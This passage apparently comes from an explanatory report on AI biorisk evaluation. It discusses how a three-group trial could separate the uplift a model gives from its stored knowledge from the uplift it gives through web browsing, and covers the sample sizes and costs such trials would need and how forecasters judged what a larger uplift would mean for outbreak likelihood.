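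Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people succeed with the web alone, 30% with a model that cannot browse, and 35% with the same model when it can browse. The browsing model's total uplift over the web is 15 percentage points, with 10 from the model's stored knowledge and reasoning and 5 from browsing. A trial that compared only the browsing model with the web would measure the total uplift but not how much came from browsing, so a developer would not know how much risk it could remove by turning browsing off.

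This would also test a claim by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a "stark qualitative difference" between receiving a synthesised answer and trying to find the pieces oneself. The claim is plausible, but a model without web access can also synthesise what it learned in training.

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have used this design for biological risk. The number of participants needed is a serious obstacle. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, or roughly 1,300 for three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10% with a conventional two-sided test. Detecting the effect of browsing could take even more people, because it is only part of the total uplift.

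METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. METR considers cost less of a barrier than people might assume. A three-group version with 1,300 people would cost about $16 million if costs rose in proportion. A computer-based trial would be much cheaper because each person can answer many questions under all three conditions. It would be a sensible first step, although its results might not apply to laboratory work.

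There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. Anthropic asked participants in its exercises with newer models for written plans and protocols. In May 2026 Hindustan Times reported that Active Site intended to publish a follow-up trial later that year, but no results seem to have appeared by early October.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a very different result from the original, forecasters would associate it with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a collective judgement and is not based on observed outbreaks.
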